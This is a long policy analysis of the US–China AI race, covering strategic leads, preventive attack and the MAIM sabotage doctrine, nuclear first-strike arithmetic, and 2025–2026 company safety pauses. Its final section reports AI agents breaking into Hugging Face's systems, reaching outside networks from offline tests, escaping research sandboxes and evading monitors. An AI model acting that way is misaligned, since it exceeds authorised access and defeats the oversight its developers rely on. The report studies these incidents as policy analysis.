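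The two estimates can both be right. Chinese companies with far fewer chips could stay a few months behind by copying, publishing good research of their own and using their chips efficiently. The difference in chips would matter most in an intelligence explosion. If two countries had equally good models, one with ten times the computing power would still be stronger, because it could put about ten times as many copies of its model to work on AI research. In an ordinary commercial contest, a three-month gap may hardly matter.

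Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that a single figure for the lead means little. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories, and the top position on a leaderboard can change within a month. He asks instead whether a particular advantage lets one side do something to the other that it cannot counter, such as attack its weapons or power grids in a way it could neither detect nor repair.

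### Sprinters, marathoners and sceptics

Webster, an energy and security analyst at the Atlantic Council, sorts American opinion into three camps. Sprinters expect AGI soon and think the first country to get it will probably have a permanent advantage. He counts Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and some national security officials among them. Marathoners expect AI to improve one industry after another, perhaps without ever reaching AGI. He considers this the dominant view among experts in both the United States and China. Sceptics think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all, and compare the current boom to the dot-com bubble.

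Each view leads to a different budget. A government that expected a sprint would build enormous data centres for training models, hoard chips and immediately give visas to the best researchers. It might cancel a new fighter aircraft or submarine to pay for this. A government that expected a long contest would spend more on running existing models, with smaller data centres near their users, a bigger electricity grid and better technical education at home. A sceptical government would put the money into ships and missiles.

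Webster recommends the marathon for now, because a government that follows it can speed up if AGI looks close. His judgement in August 2025 that AGI was unlikely in the near term now looks weaker than the rest of his argument, because progress has been very fast since then. But a flexible plan is especially useful when forecasts are poor. The plan's weakness is that a government may not recognise when to start sprinting, especially if the decisive progress happens inside a company.

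The economist Jason Furman, a former adviser to President Obama, does not think the race can be won. "I don't think there is a finish line," he said in *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), a Harvard Gazette interview. He compares AI to cars. If the fastest car goes from 300 to 500 miles an hour, racing drivers care, but everyone else can manage with 100. Each country will also learn from and copy the other. AI companies lack the network effects that protected Facebook, which people joined because their friends were there, and users can easily switch from one chatbot to another.

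Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model may be useless. He also accepts that the best model matters for cutting-edge research. Someone who expects a sprint would reply that this includes AI research, where the best model can help design the next one. Furman's view is convincing for most of the economy, but it doesn't settle whether a lead in a few fields could become decisive.

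### Does time favour China?

If America leads in models and chips while China leads in electricity and factories, a short contest might favour America and a long one China. Few people say this outright, but many of the arguments on both sides imply it. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies were starting from great strength and mostly had to avoid squandering it. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that limits on chip sales could keep democracies ahead, perhaps only for a while, but that a temporary lead could become lasting if AI helped to build better AI. The Cipher Brief, by contrast, argues that while America chases superintelligence, China is building the industrial base that will shape how about 150 countries use AI.

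The evidence supports only part of this. China's strengths in manufacturing and electricity took decades to build and will not disappear soon, whereas Chinese companies can copy an American model within months. But some American strengths also last. According to Astral Codex Ten, the American advantage in computing power was growing every day in 2025. The United States has wealthy allies and can still attract foreign researchers. China has an ageing population, and its government may restrict AI that threatens its authority. Nobody can say with much confidence who would win a contest lasting 20 years.

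The claim is still dangerous, because it gives Americans a reason to hurry. With C = 1 and the first set of numbers in the sprint-or-patience calculation, a sprint was the better choice only if the chance of winning a long contest was below about 38%. That is a pessimistic estimate, given America's advantages in chips, capital and research. Webster warns that if the United States spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a sprint and AGI did not arrive, China could secure its industrial dominance in the meantime. If, for that reason, a failed sprint reduces the chance of winning a long contest by 0.2 instead of 0.1, the threshold falls to about 31%.

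China may feel the opposite pressure. Bauschard points out that an overwhelming American lead might push Beijing to act against Taiwan or the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* also expects a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly over Taiwan. Each government could therefore believe that time was against it, because the Americans fear China's industry and the Chinese fear an American breakthrough. American and Chinese officials have to judge a race whose length nobody knows, whereas Germany's General Staff in 1914 had at least some figures on Russian rearmament.

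### Spending the lead on safety

In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed another use for the lead. Bauschard reports that Amodei argued democracies could slow AI development, but only by as much as American companies were ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, the Chinese projects could overtake them. He thought those projects would run risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if the projects avoided a disaster, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones.

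This resembles Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" a lead, except that Aschenbrenner wanted to use it during the intelligence explosion and Amodei wants companies to begin pacing themselves now. How long they can slow down depends on the size of the lead. A three-month lead allows American companies a total delay of three months before the race is level, while a two-year lead gives them time for serious research. Using up the lead would also create the situation Amodei told ChinaTalk he feared, a race in which the two countries were level. His proposal therefore makes most sense if companies keep part of the lead in reserve, or if export controls and better security keep adding to it.

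The American lead might last longer than it seems if Chinese progress depends on American progress. *America First*, an essay published in the summer of 2026, suggests that coordinated pacing by American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere too. If each American delay holds rivals up for a fraction f of the same time, because they have less to copy, then a lead of L allows a total delay of L/(1 − f). With a lead of three months and f = 0.5, American companies could delay for six months before their rivals caught up. *America First* describes its argument as speculative, and nobody has a good estimate of f.

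Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. His main objection is that Amodei does not explain how a lead in models would become military domination, which would still require people to build drones, find minerals and train soldiers. Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but assuming, when he discusses China, that the same systems will obey their governments. This second criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei mentions the risk of Chinese projects losing control before he turns to what China could do if they succeeded.

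A more practical problem is that the American government seems to want to keep its lead rather than use it to slow down. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Companies could still slow down on their own, but any company that did so alone would risk losing customers to the others.

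### The US–China dialogue

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange by November. The Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed on Trump's term. Because "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, its use doesn't mean that the governments have agreed to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense.

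Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the aim was to prevent misunderstandings, exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, and keep human judgement in command, and that the United States and China would continue to compete. On 16 November the administration tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt. China threatened countermeasures. Trump suggested that he might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones were available.

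Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This would go further than the November 2024 understanding in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports that, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua, Xi spoke only of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control.

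In a speech at the same summit, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation that might restrain AI, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports. He conceded that the technology had some bad elements and needed careful handling. China's account of the meeting included a promise of closer cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

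As of late November 2026, neither government appears to have published results from a formal session of the dialogue, so it consists mainly of the incident channel, the plan to compare testing methods, and Bessent's account of the military understanding. An incident channel could help create the shared knowledge of danger that Abraham and colleagues think cooperation needs. The announced agreements do not limit how fast either country develops AI or give either side a way to check what the other is building. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

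## Sabotage and preventive attack on a rival's AI project

A government that expects to lose the race could try to stop its rival by force, using hackers, saboteurs or missiles, instead of negotiating. Data centres have already become military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, although as part of a wider conflict with the United States and not to hold back an AI project.

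The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller calls preventive attack the path to war most relevant to the AGI race. He makes this claim in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. An attacker could target chip factories, power supplies or researchers, as well as data centres and the models themselves.

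### Why a state might attack before it loses

War is destructive, so two states that agree on who would probably win should both prefer a deal that reflects those odds. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers was that a state growing stronger cannot commit to keeping today's bargain. Robert Powell developed the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

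In a simple version, two states dispute a prize worth 1. The declining state would win a war with probability *p*₁ now but only *p*₂ later. War would reduce the declining state's payoff by *a* and the rising state's by *b*.

1. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect p₁ − a.
2. If it waits, the rising state could later get 1 − p₂ − b by fighting. The rising state won't settle for less, so the declining state can get at most p₂ + b.
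3. Attacking now is better than the best possible deal when p₁ − a > p₂ + b, which is the same as p₁ − p₂ > a + b.

The declining state therefore attacks if waiting would reduce its chances by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Suppose that its chances will fall from 0.6 to 0.1:

| | War costs each side 0.15 | War costs each side 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of winning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
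| Combined costs | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Value of attacking now | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Best deal available later | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Result | Attack | No attack |

When war costs each side 0.15, the rising state could promise the declining state half the prize, but the promise would not be credible. Once the rising state's chance of winning had risen to 0.9, it could expect 0.75 from a war and would have no reason to accept 0.5. Costs as high as 0.5 are plausible if both sides can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Peace is then possible because the declining state could get as much as 0.6 later, but it will still attack if it expects to get less than 0.1.

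Covert sabotage may cost far less than war. If it costs each side only 0.02, a state has reason to try it whenever waiting would reduce its chances by more than four percentage points. Mueller warns that defences alone may not deter an attack that costs almost nothing, since even a tiny chance of success can justify it. But the calculation assumes that an attack settles the dispute. An attack on an AI project may delay it by only a few months, after which the attacker would face the same choice against an angrier rival.

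A state might also attack because it fears that its rival will lose control of its AI. Tan's model of the AGI race doesn't include attacks, since each state can only deploy first or follow. In one of his examples, the leader's expected payoff is −0.6 and the follower's is −2. If sabotage could stop anyone from deploying, the attacker's payoff would be 0 minus its losses from the attack, so a state would prefer sabotage to leading or following if those losses were below 0.6.

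### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage already restrains the great powers. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers dares to attack because the other could still destroy it.

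"Superintelligence Strategy" claims that any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. Rivals would have a reason to do so whether or not they thought the project was safe, because the state could dominate them if it kept control of its AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control.

The paper sets out a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

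1. Spy on the project.
2. Sabotage it covertly, so that its systems perform badly or its equipment fails.
3. Launch open cyberattacks on its data centres or their power supply.
4. Attack the data centres or power plants physically.
5. Widen the conflict, for example by threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They want governments to get better at cyber-sabotage so they don't have to resort to missiles.

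For the threat to work, rivals must be able to see the project and disable it, and everyone must know what would provoke them to do so. The paper argues that the first two conditions are met, because most AI companies are easy to spy on and nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and push the cost of the project into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still sabotage it. The paper recommends an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences.

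It is harder to say what should provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI systems that do AI research without people. They expect that a state pursuing this at full speed would lose control of its AI. They want governments to agree on the steps of the ladder in advance and to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services such as chatbots, which inspectors could help verify. Eventually an AI might do the inspecting and report only whether a site complied, so that the site's secrets stay protected. The paper also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. It treats the standoff as a temporary way to gain time for states to agree on verification.

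One weakness of the comparison with nuclear weapons is timing. A nuclear power can retaliate hours or even days after an attack, and the threat still deters. Under MAIM, the rival has to act before the project is finished. If it notices too late or hesitates too long, it may lose its only chance.

### Objections and replies

Writing for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by one of the three, summarizes their main objections. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point to attack. The threat of attack probably wouldn't stop AI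 progress, least of all in a country that thought it could reach superintelligence first.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, brings together the arguments on both sides. Oscar Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The critics he draws on come from RAND, IAPS and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and include David Abecassis of MIRI and Peter Wildeford, who had written on the subject with Delaney himself. He also uses a reply by Hendrycks and Khoja. He divides the case for MAIM into three claims and gives his own probability for each:

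| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25%, but the result is sensitive to the inputs. It would be 51% if all three figures were 80%, and 12.5% if they were all 50%. The method may also miss the case in which deterrence works best. If the threat alone kept the United States from racing, China would never have to attack, and the second claim would be false even though MAIM had succeeded.

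It is unclear whether China would see the danger in time. Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI closely, and thinks a takeoff lasting months or years would give China time to respond. But many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so even good spies might report what an American laboratory has built without knowing what it will make possible.

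Most critics worry about the lack of a clear line for when to attack. The United States could expand its data centres and training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, so AI research without people may arrive gradually too. Defenders of MAIM reply that a vague threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but the risk probably makes it more careful. China could also start with small cyberattacks, which would show Washington how seriously it took the matter and leave time to negotiate.

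This reply is stronger for cyberattacks than for missiles. Governments already carry out cyberattacks on one another, but no nuclear power has bombed another's data centres, and China would have to fear a fierce response if it bombed America's. A small attack is safer for the attacker but will probably delay the project less. China might also decide to keep stealing American models, which would give it little reason to destroy the laboratories that make them.

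Even a damaging attack might not make the United States give in. Delaney thinks most Americans would rather avoid a nuclear war than achieve dominance, and that China would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange. But American leaders might not want to look weak, or might believe China was bluffing. They could also try to continue training in hardened data centres or spread it across many sites, but that would be expensive and slow, and China might catch up in the meantime.

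RAND's objection that there are hundreds of targets is strong against a plan to destroy American AI as a whole. It is weaker against a plan to delay one very large training project, because the most advanced chips are concentrated in relatively few places. The objections about intelligence and thresholds apply to both plans.

MAIM's supporters and opponents also disagree about how secure AI companies should be. Delaney says that anyone who favours MAIM should not want AI companies to reach the highest security level, because rivals need to be able to see and disable the companies' projects. But the weaknesses that allow sabotage would also let a rival steal the model, so a country that kept them would give away its lead.

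### When is a preventive attack likely?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied three ways the race could lead to a preventive war. They judged such a war unlikely in absolute terms, but judged a state more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

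In their framework, as the newsletter Import AI reports it, the pressure to attack depends on four things:

- the kind of shift in power that the state expects
- how well an attack would work
- how much it would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable anyway

The danger rises if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. It rises further if they expect these changes to come quickly and the first country's advantage to last.

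These factors suggest why a country with a monopoly on AGI might be more tempted to attack than a laggard. It can use AGI in the attack, and it knows from experience what the technology can do. A laggard would have to attack a stronger rival on the basis of a forecast. Suppose that the country with the monopoly would win a war with probability 0.9 now but only 0.5 after its rival catches up. It should attack if the combined losses from war are below 0.4 of the value at stake. This is a problem for the case for a sprint, since the sprinter might start a war after winning the race. The United States did not attack during its nuclear monopoly, but it had few bombs for most of that time.

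Mueller adds that China may not want to attack. Its leaders could let the Americans reach AGI first, copy the technology and try to make better use of it. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. He expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, because everyone can see how destructive they would be. He worries more about small or hidden attacks that seem low-risk but lead to a larger conflict.

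Threats of retaliation in kind might not stop a government that is considering an attack on a rival's AI project. Mueller cites Rehman and colleagues' point that a state losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI industry to do more damage to the leader's.

### Could advanced AI disarm a nuclear power?

The expected losses from war are so high in these calculations because of nuclear retaliation. If AI could remove that threat, a leader could attack with few losses, and a laggard would have much more to fear from waiting. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that better sensors and analysis could make the oceans "transparent", revealing where nuclear submarines are. They also suggest that AI might locate every mobile missile launcher, or design a missile defence that stopped any missiles that survived a first strike.

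In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AI could do any of this reliably. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as intended in an operation that nobody could rehearse. He does not see how even a superintelligence could calculate the operation's chance of success with any confidence.

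A little arithmetic supports him. Suppose a country has 110 separate nuclear targets and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 33% chance of destroying them all, and one surviving submarine could destroy several cities. To be about 99% sure of destroying every target, the attacker would need a 99.99% chance against each.

The defender can also respond by adding decoys, moving its forces at random and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Fearon credits a colleague with suggesting that a country worried about its missile submarines being found at sea could put them in a large lake, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. The RAND researcher Edward Geist, whom Fearon cites, argues that combining all the sensor data for a perfect first strike may be too hard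 for any computer.

Missile defence has similar problems, and even a perfect system would not be enough, because a country can deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons have changed conflict between major powers from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, into an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. North Korea is far weaker than the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Even enormous economic growth from AGI would not change that.

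Those who expect submarines and mobile missiles to become easier to find may still be right. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against forces deployed as they are today, but he argues that the target would adapt. His confidence depends on the target having time to do so, which it might not have in a very fast takeoff. The attacker would need time too. An AI might design a better sensor network in a week, but somebody would still have to build it, put it in the sea or in orbit, and connect it to weapons.

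A cyberattack could come sooner because it needs less new hardware. Fearon expects its effects to be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical attack or overthrow the target's government. Delaney thinks an early superintelligence would probably leave dozens of the target's warheads usable. Nobody can rule out an unforeseen weapon, but on present evidence an attacker could hardly be certain enough of success to risk retaliation against its own cities.

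### Why a false belief could be dangerous

The declining state's decision depends entirely on what its leaders expect. In the example where each side loses 0.5 by fighting, attacking now is worth 0.1 and a later deal could be worth up to 0.6, so the declining state waits. Suppose its leaders become convinced that the rival's AI will soon be able to destroy their nuclear forces. They now expect to have no chance of winning a later war, and they think the rival would lose only 0.05 by fighting it. The best later deal they can hope for is then worth 0.05, so they attack, even though a war today would be as terrible as before. They would attack even if they were wrong about what the rival's AI could do.

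Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike and neither can safely wait for proof. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, and that benchmarks measure its abilities poorly. One side might not know that hackers had already compromised its systems. Both governments could therefore enter a crisis believing they would win.

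A state that wrongly fears losing its weapons in a first strike could also create a real danger by letting commanders or machines launch them with less supervision. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as the "dead hand", to ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

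Mueller advises the leading country to avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces. He acknowledges that this will be difficult, because companies attract investment by making such claims. Trump's statement that whoever wins AI wins is unhelpful because it also exaggerates the advantage.

A dominant country could break its promises of good behaviour, which is the weakness Fearon and Powell identified. Delaney considers a partial remedy in which the United States would build a rule into its AI systems that they must not help it overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a replacement without the rule. He suspects that Washington would not want to restrict itself that much. China would also need a way to check that the rule was in place and worked.

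### Does the threat slow the race?

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to delay superintelligence, because a state has little reason to spend huge sums on a project that others will disable. The sprint-or-patience calculation partly supports this, since a lower chance of a quick win makes a sprint less attractive.

A state that starts anyway has good reason to finish quickly and to hide the project. Suppose, for illustration, that rivals have a 5% chance each month of finding and disabling it. The project has a 29% chance of finishing if it takes 24 months, 54% if it takes 12, and 74% if it takes six. If secrecy cuts the monthly risk to 1%, the 24-month project has a 79% chance. The managers could save time by testing less, and they could protect the secret by keeping outside safety researchers away.

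Secrecy would also weaken the deterrent, since rivals cannot threaten a project they don't know about. They might suspect every large data centre, and restraint would be harder to sustain, as it is for the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Because sabotage can be covert and training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, a laboratory might also blame a rival for its own mistake. The new US–China incident channel could help, if the two governments are willing to use it for such an awkward subject.

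Whether the threat slows a racer depends largely on what the racer can do to avoid an attack. American companies would have a reason to stay below an agreed limit if China could check that they had, and would then leave their projects alone. But if China might attack simply because the United States was ahead, stopping early would not protect the Americans, and they would do better to hurry. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, makes a similar distinction. He would have a coalition of states threaten force only in extreme cases, against a country that had broken well-defined safety standards, which do not yet exist between the United States and China.

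Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the most dangerous time is the long period of uncertainty before AGI, when rivals don't know each other's capabilities. She thinks faster and more open progress might be safer. If she is right, a standoff that delayed AGI for years and drove projects into hiding would reduce stability. Brundage disagrees about speed because he expects hurried competitors to neglect safety and security. Both would have reason to dislike a threat that made projects faster and more secretive, Kreps because of the secrecy and Brundage because of the speed.

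*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster, regardless of who is ahead or how fast AI develops. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons. This conflicts in part with MAIM, which requires both countries to remain vulnerable. However, a country can keep backups and spread its everyday AI services over many sites while leaving its most advanced project open to inspection. That would make a general attack on its AI less rewarding without giving its rival a new reason to fear a secret sprint to advanced AI.

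## The leading AI companies in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and early 2026, leading AI companies shortened some of their safety tests and weakened some of their promises. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both held back models or delayed training. Competition clearly influenced some of the promises, but its effect on what the companies did is harder to establish.

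### Shorter tests and weaker promises

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check new models for dangerous abilities, compared with months for earlier models. People familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both explanations may be true, but testers with only a few days are less likely to find a danger that nobody thought to write an automated test for.

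The same month, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards its models need. Under the clause, OpenAI might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already had a similar clause. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival's model posed a serious danger anyway, its own model would add little to the total.

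That reasoning works for some dangers. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second model with the same ability may change little. But the reasoning doesn't work for loss of control, because each system could escape separately. If two systems each carry an independent 5% risk, the combined risk is almost 10%. The clauses also allow one careless company to lower everyone's standards, and a company might invoke them after misjudging a rival. They permit weaker safeguards, but they don't show that any company has weakened its own.

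Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. This is the clearest case of a company loosening its safety policy because of competition, since Anthropic itself gave that reason.

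### What the companies held back in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models also reached external computer systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. Both companies then held back some of their work.

| Company and month | What it held back | For how long | Reason given or reported |
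|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of its training, including its largest planned run | About two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that its next model might be critically dangerous at hacking |
| Anthropic, August | Some security tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Its models had reached outside systems |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
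| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

OpenAI explained its August slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that the company moved resources towards safety. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and six days later began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model it had been worried about.

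The September pause ended on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some succeeded. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had found and barred its training systems from the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that agents could not trivially reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

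Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents evade monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

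The Wall Street Journal revealed OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in September. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so customers waited a matter of weeks for a better model.

Unlike the other cases, Anthropic's November delay did not follow an incident. Amodei announced it on 30 November in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic moved pretraining, the stage in which a new model first learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted to better protect the model's weights and better align its behaviour with what its makers intend. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

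Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. The company had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

### Did competition lose out to caution?

Tan predicted that small disasters would not slow an AI race, but these incidents did slow two companies for a few weeks. Some of the pauses may have served the companies' own interests, though. A model that breaks into another firm's systems can bring lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, and a company that cannot control its agents cannot safely use them for its own work.

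The same is partly true of Anthropic's delay, which the company disclosed to investors in October in the prospectus for its share sale. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the stated reason in the prospectus was to protect the model's weights and the company's intellectual property from theft. Better security makes it harder for a hostile state to get a dangerous model, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. Moving the 100 staff away from making models more capable is a clearer sacrifice. They are about 2% of a workforce of roughly 5,300, though they include some senior technical leaders.

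*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training starts. The post accepts that Anthropic did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to continue, and it kept releasing products on schedule. Embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with access like an employee's, could answer part of this criticism. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, describes Amodei's proposal that every leading company admit them.

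Others object that the steps are too small. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. The project wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and wants any slowdown to stay within the American lead over China.

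Employees of the companies also argued for restraint in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, told the Wall Street Journal that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. One person's account can't show how often this happened, but it describes the mechanism in the race models better than a policy document does.

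Anthropic's published promises were a poor guide to its conduct. In February it withdrew its commitment to pause even when it lacked a significant lead. In October, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own. Anthropic then delayed its next model while OpenAI was roughly level with it. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that this is sometimes true, but adds that at other times Anthropic has failed to do the right thing or had little choice.

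These pauses were short compared with the gaps between companies. They show that OpenAI and Anthropic will pause for weeks, but nobody has yet seen whether either would accept falling clearly behind.

### Did any rival gain?

By early December 2026, no rival had visibly gained a lasting lead from the pauses. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from the three largest American developers within ten days: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a week later.

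PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 passed Carbon to lead the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking. OpenAI then claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) notes that OpenAI chose the conditions for that comparison.

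OpenAI also released more models in 2026 than its main competitors, despite pausing the most. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala counted 14 by 18 November, compared with 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and seven from Meta. The count includes small, cheap models, so it measures commercial activity better than progress at the frontier.

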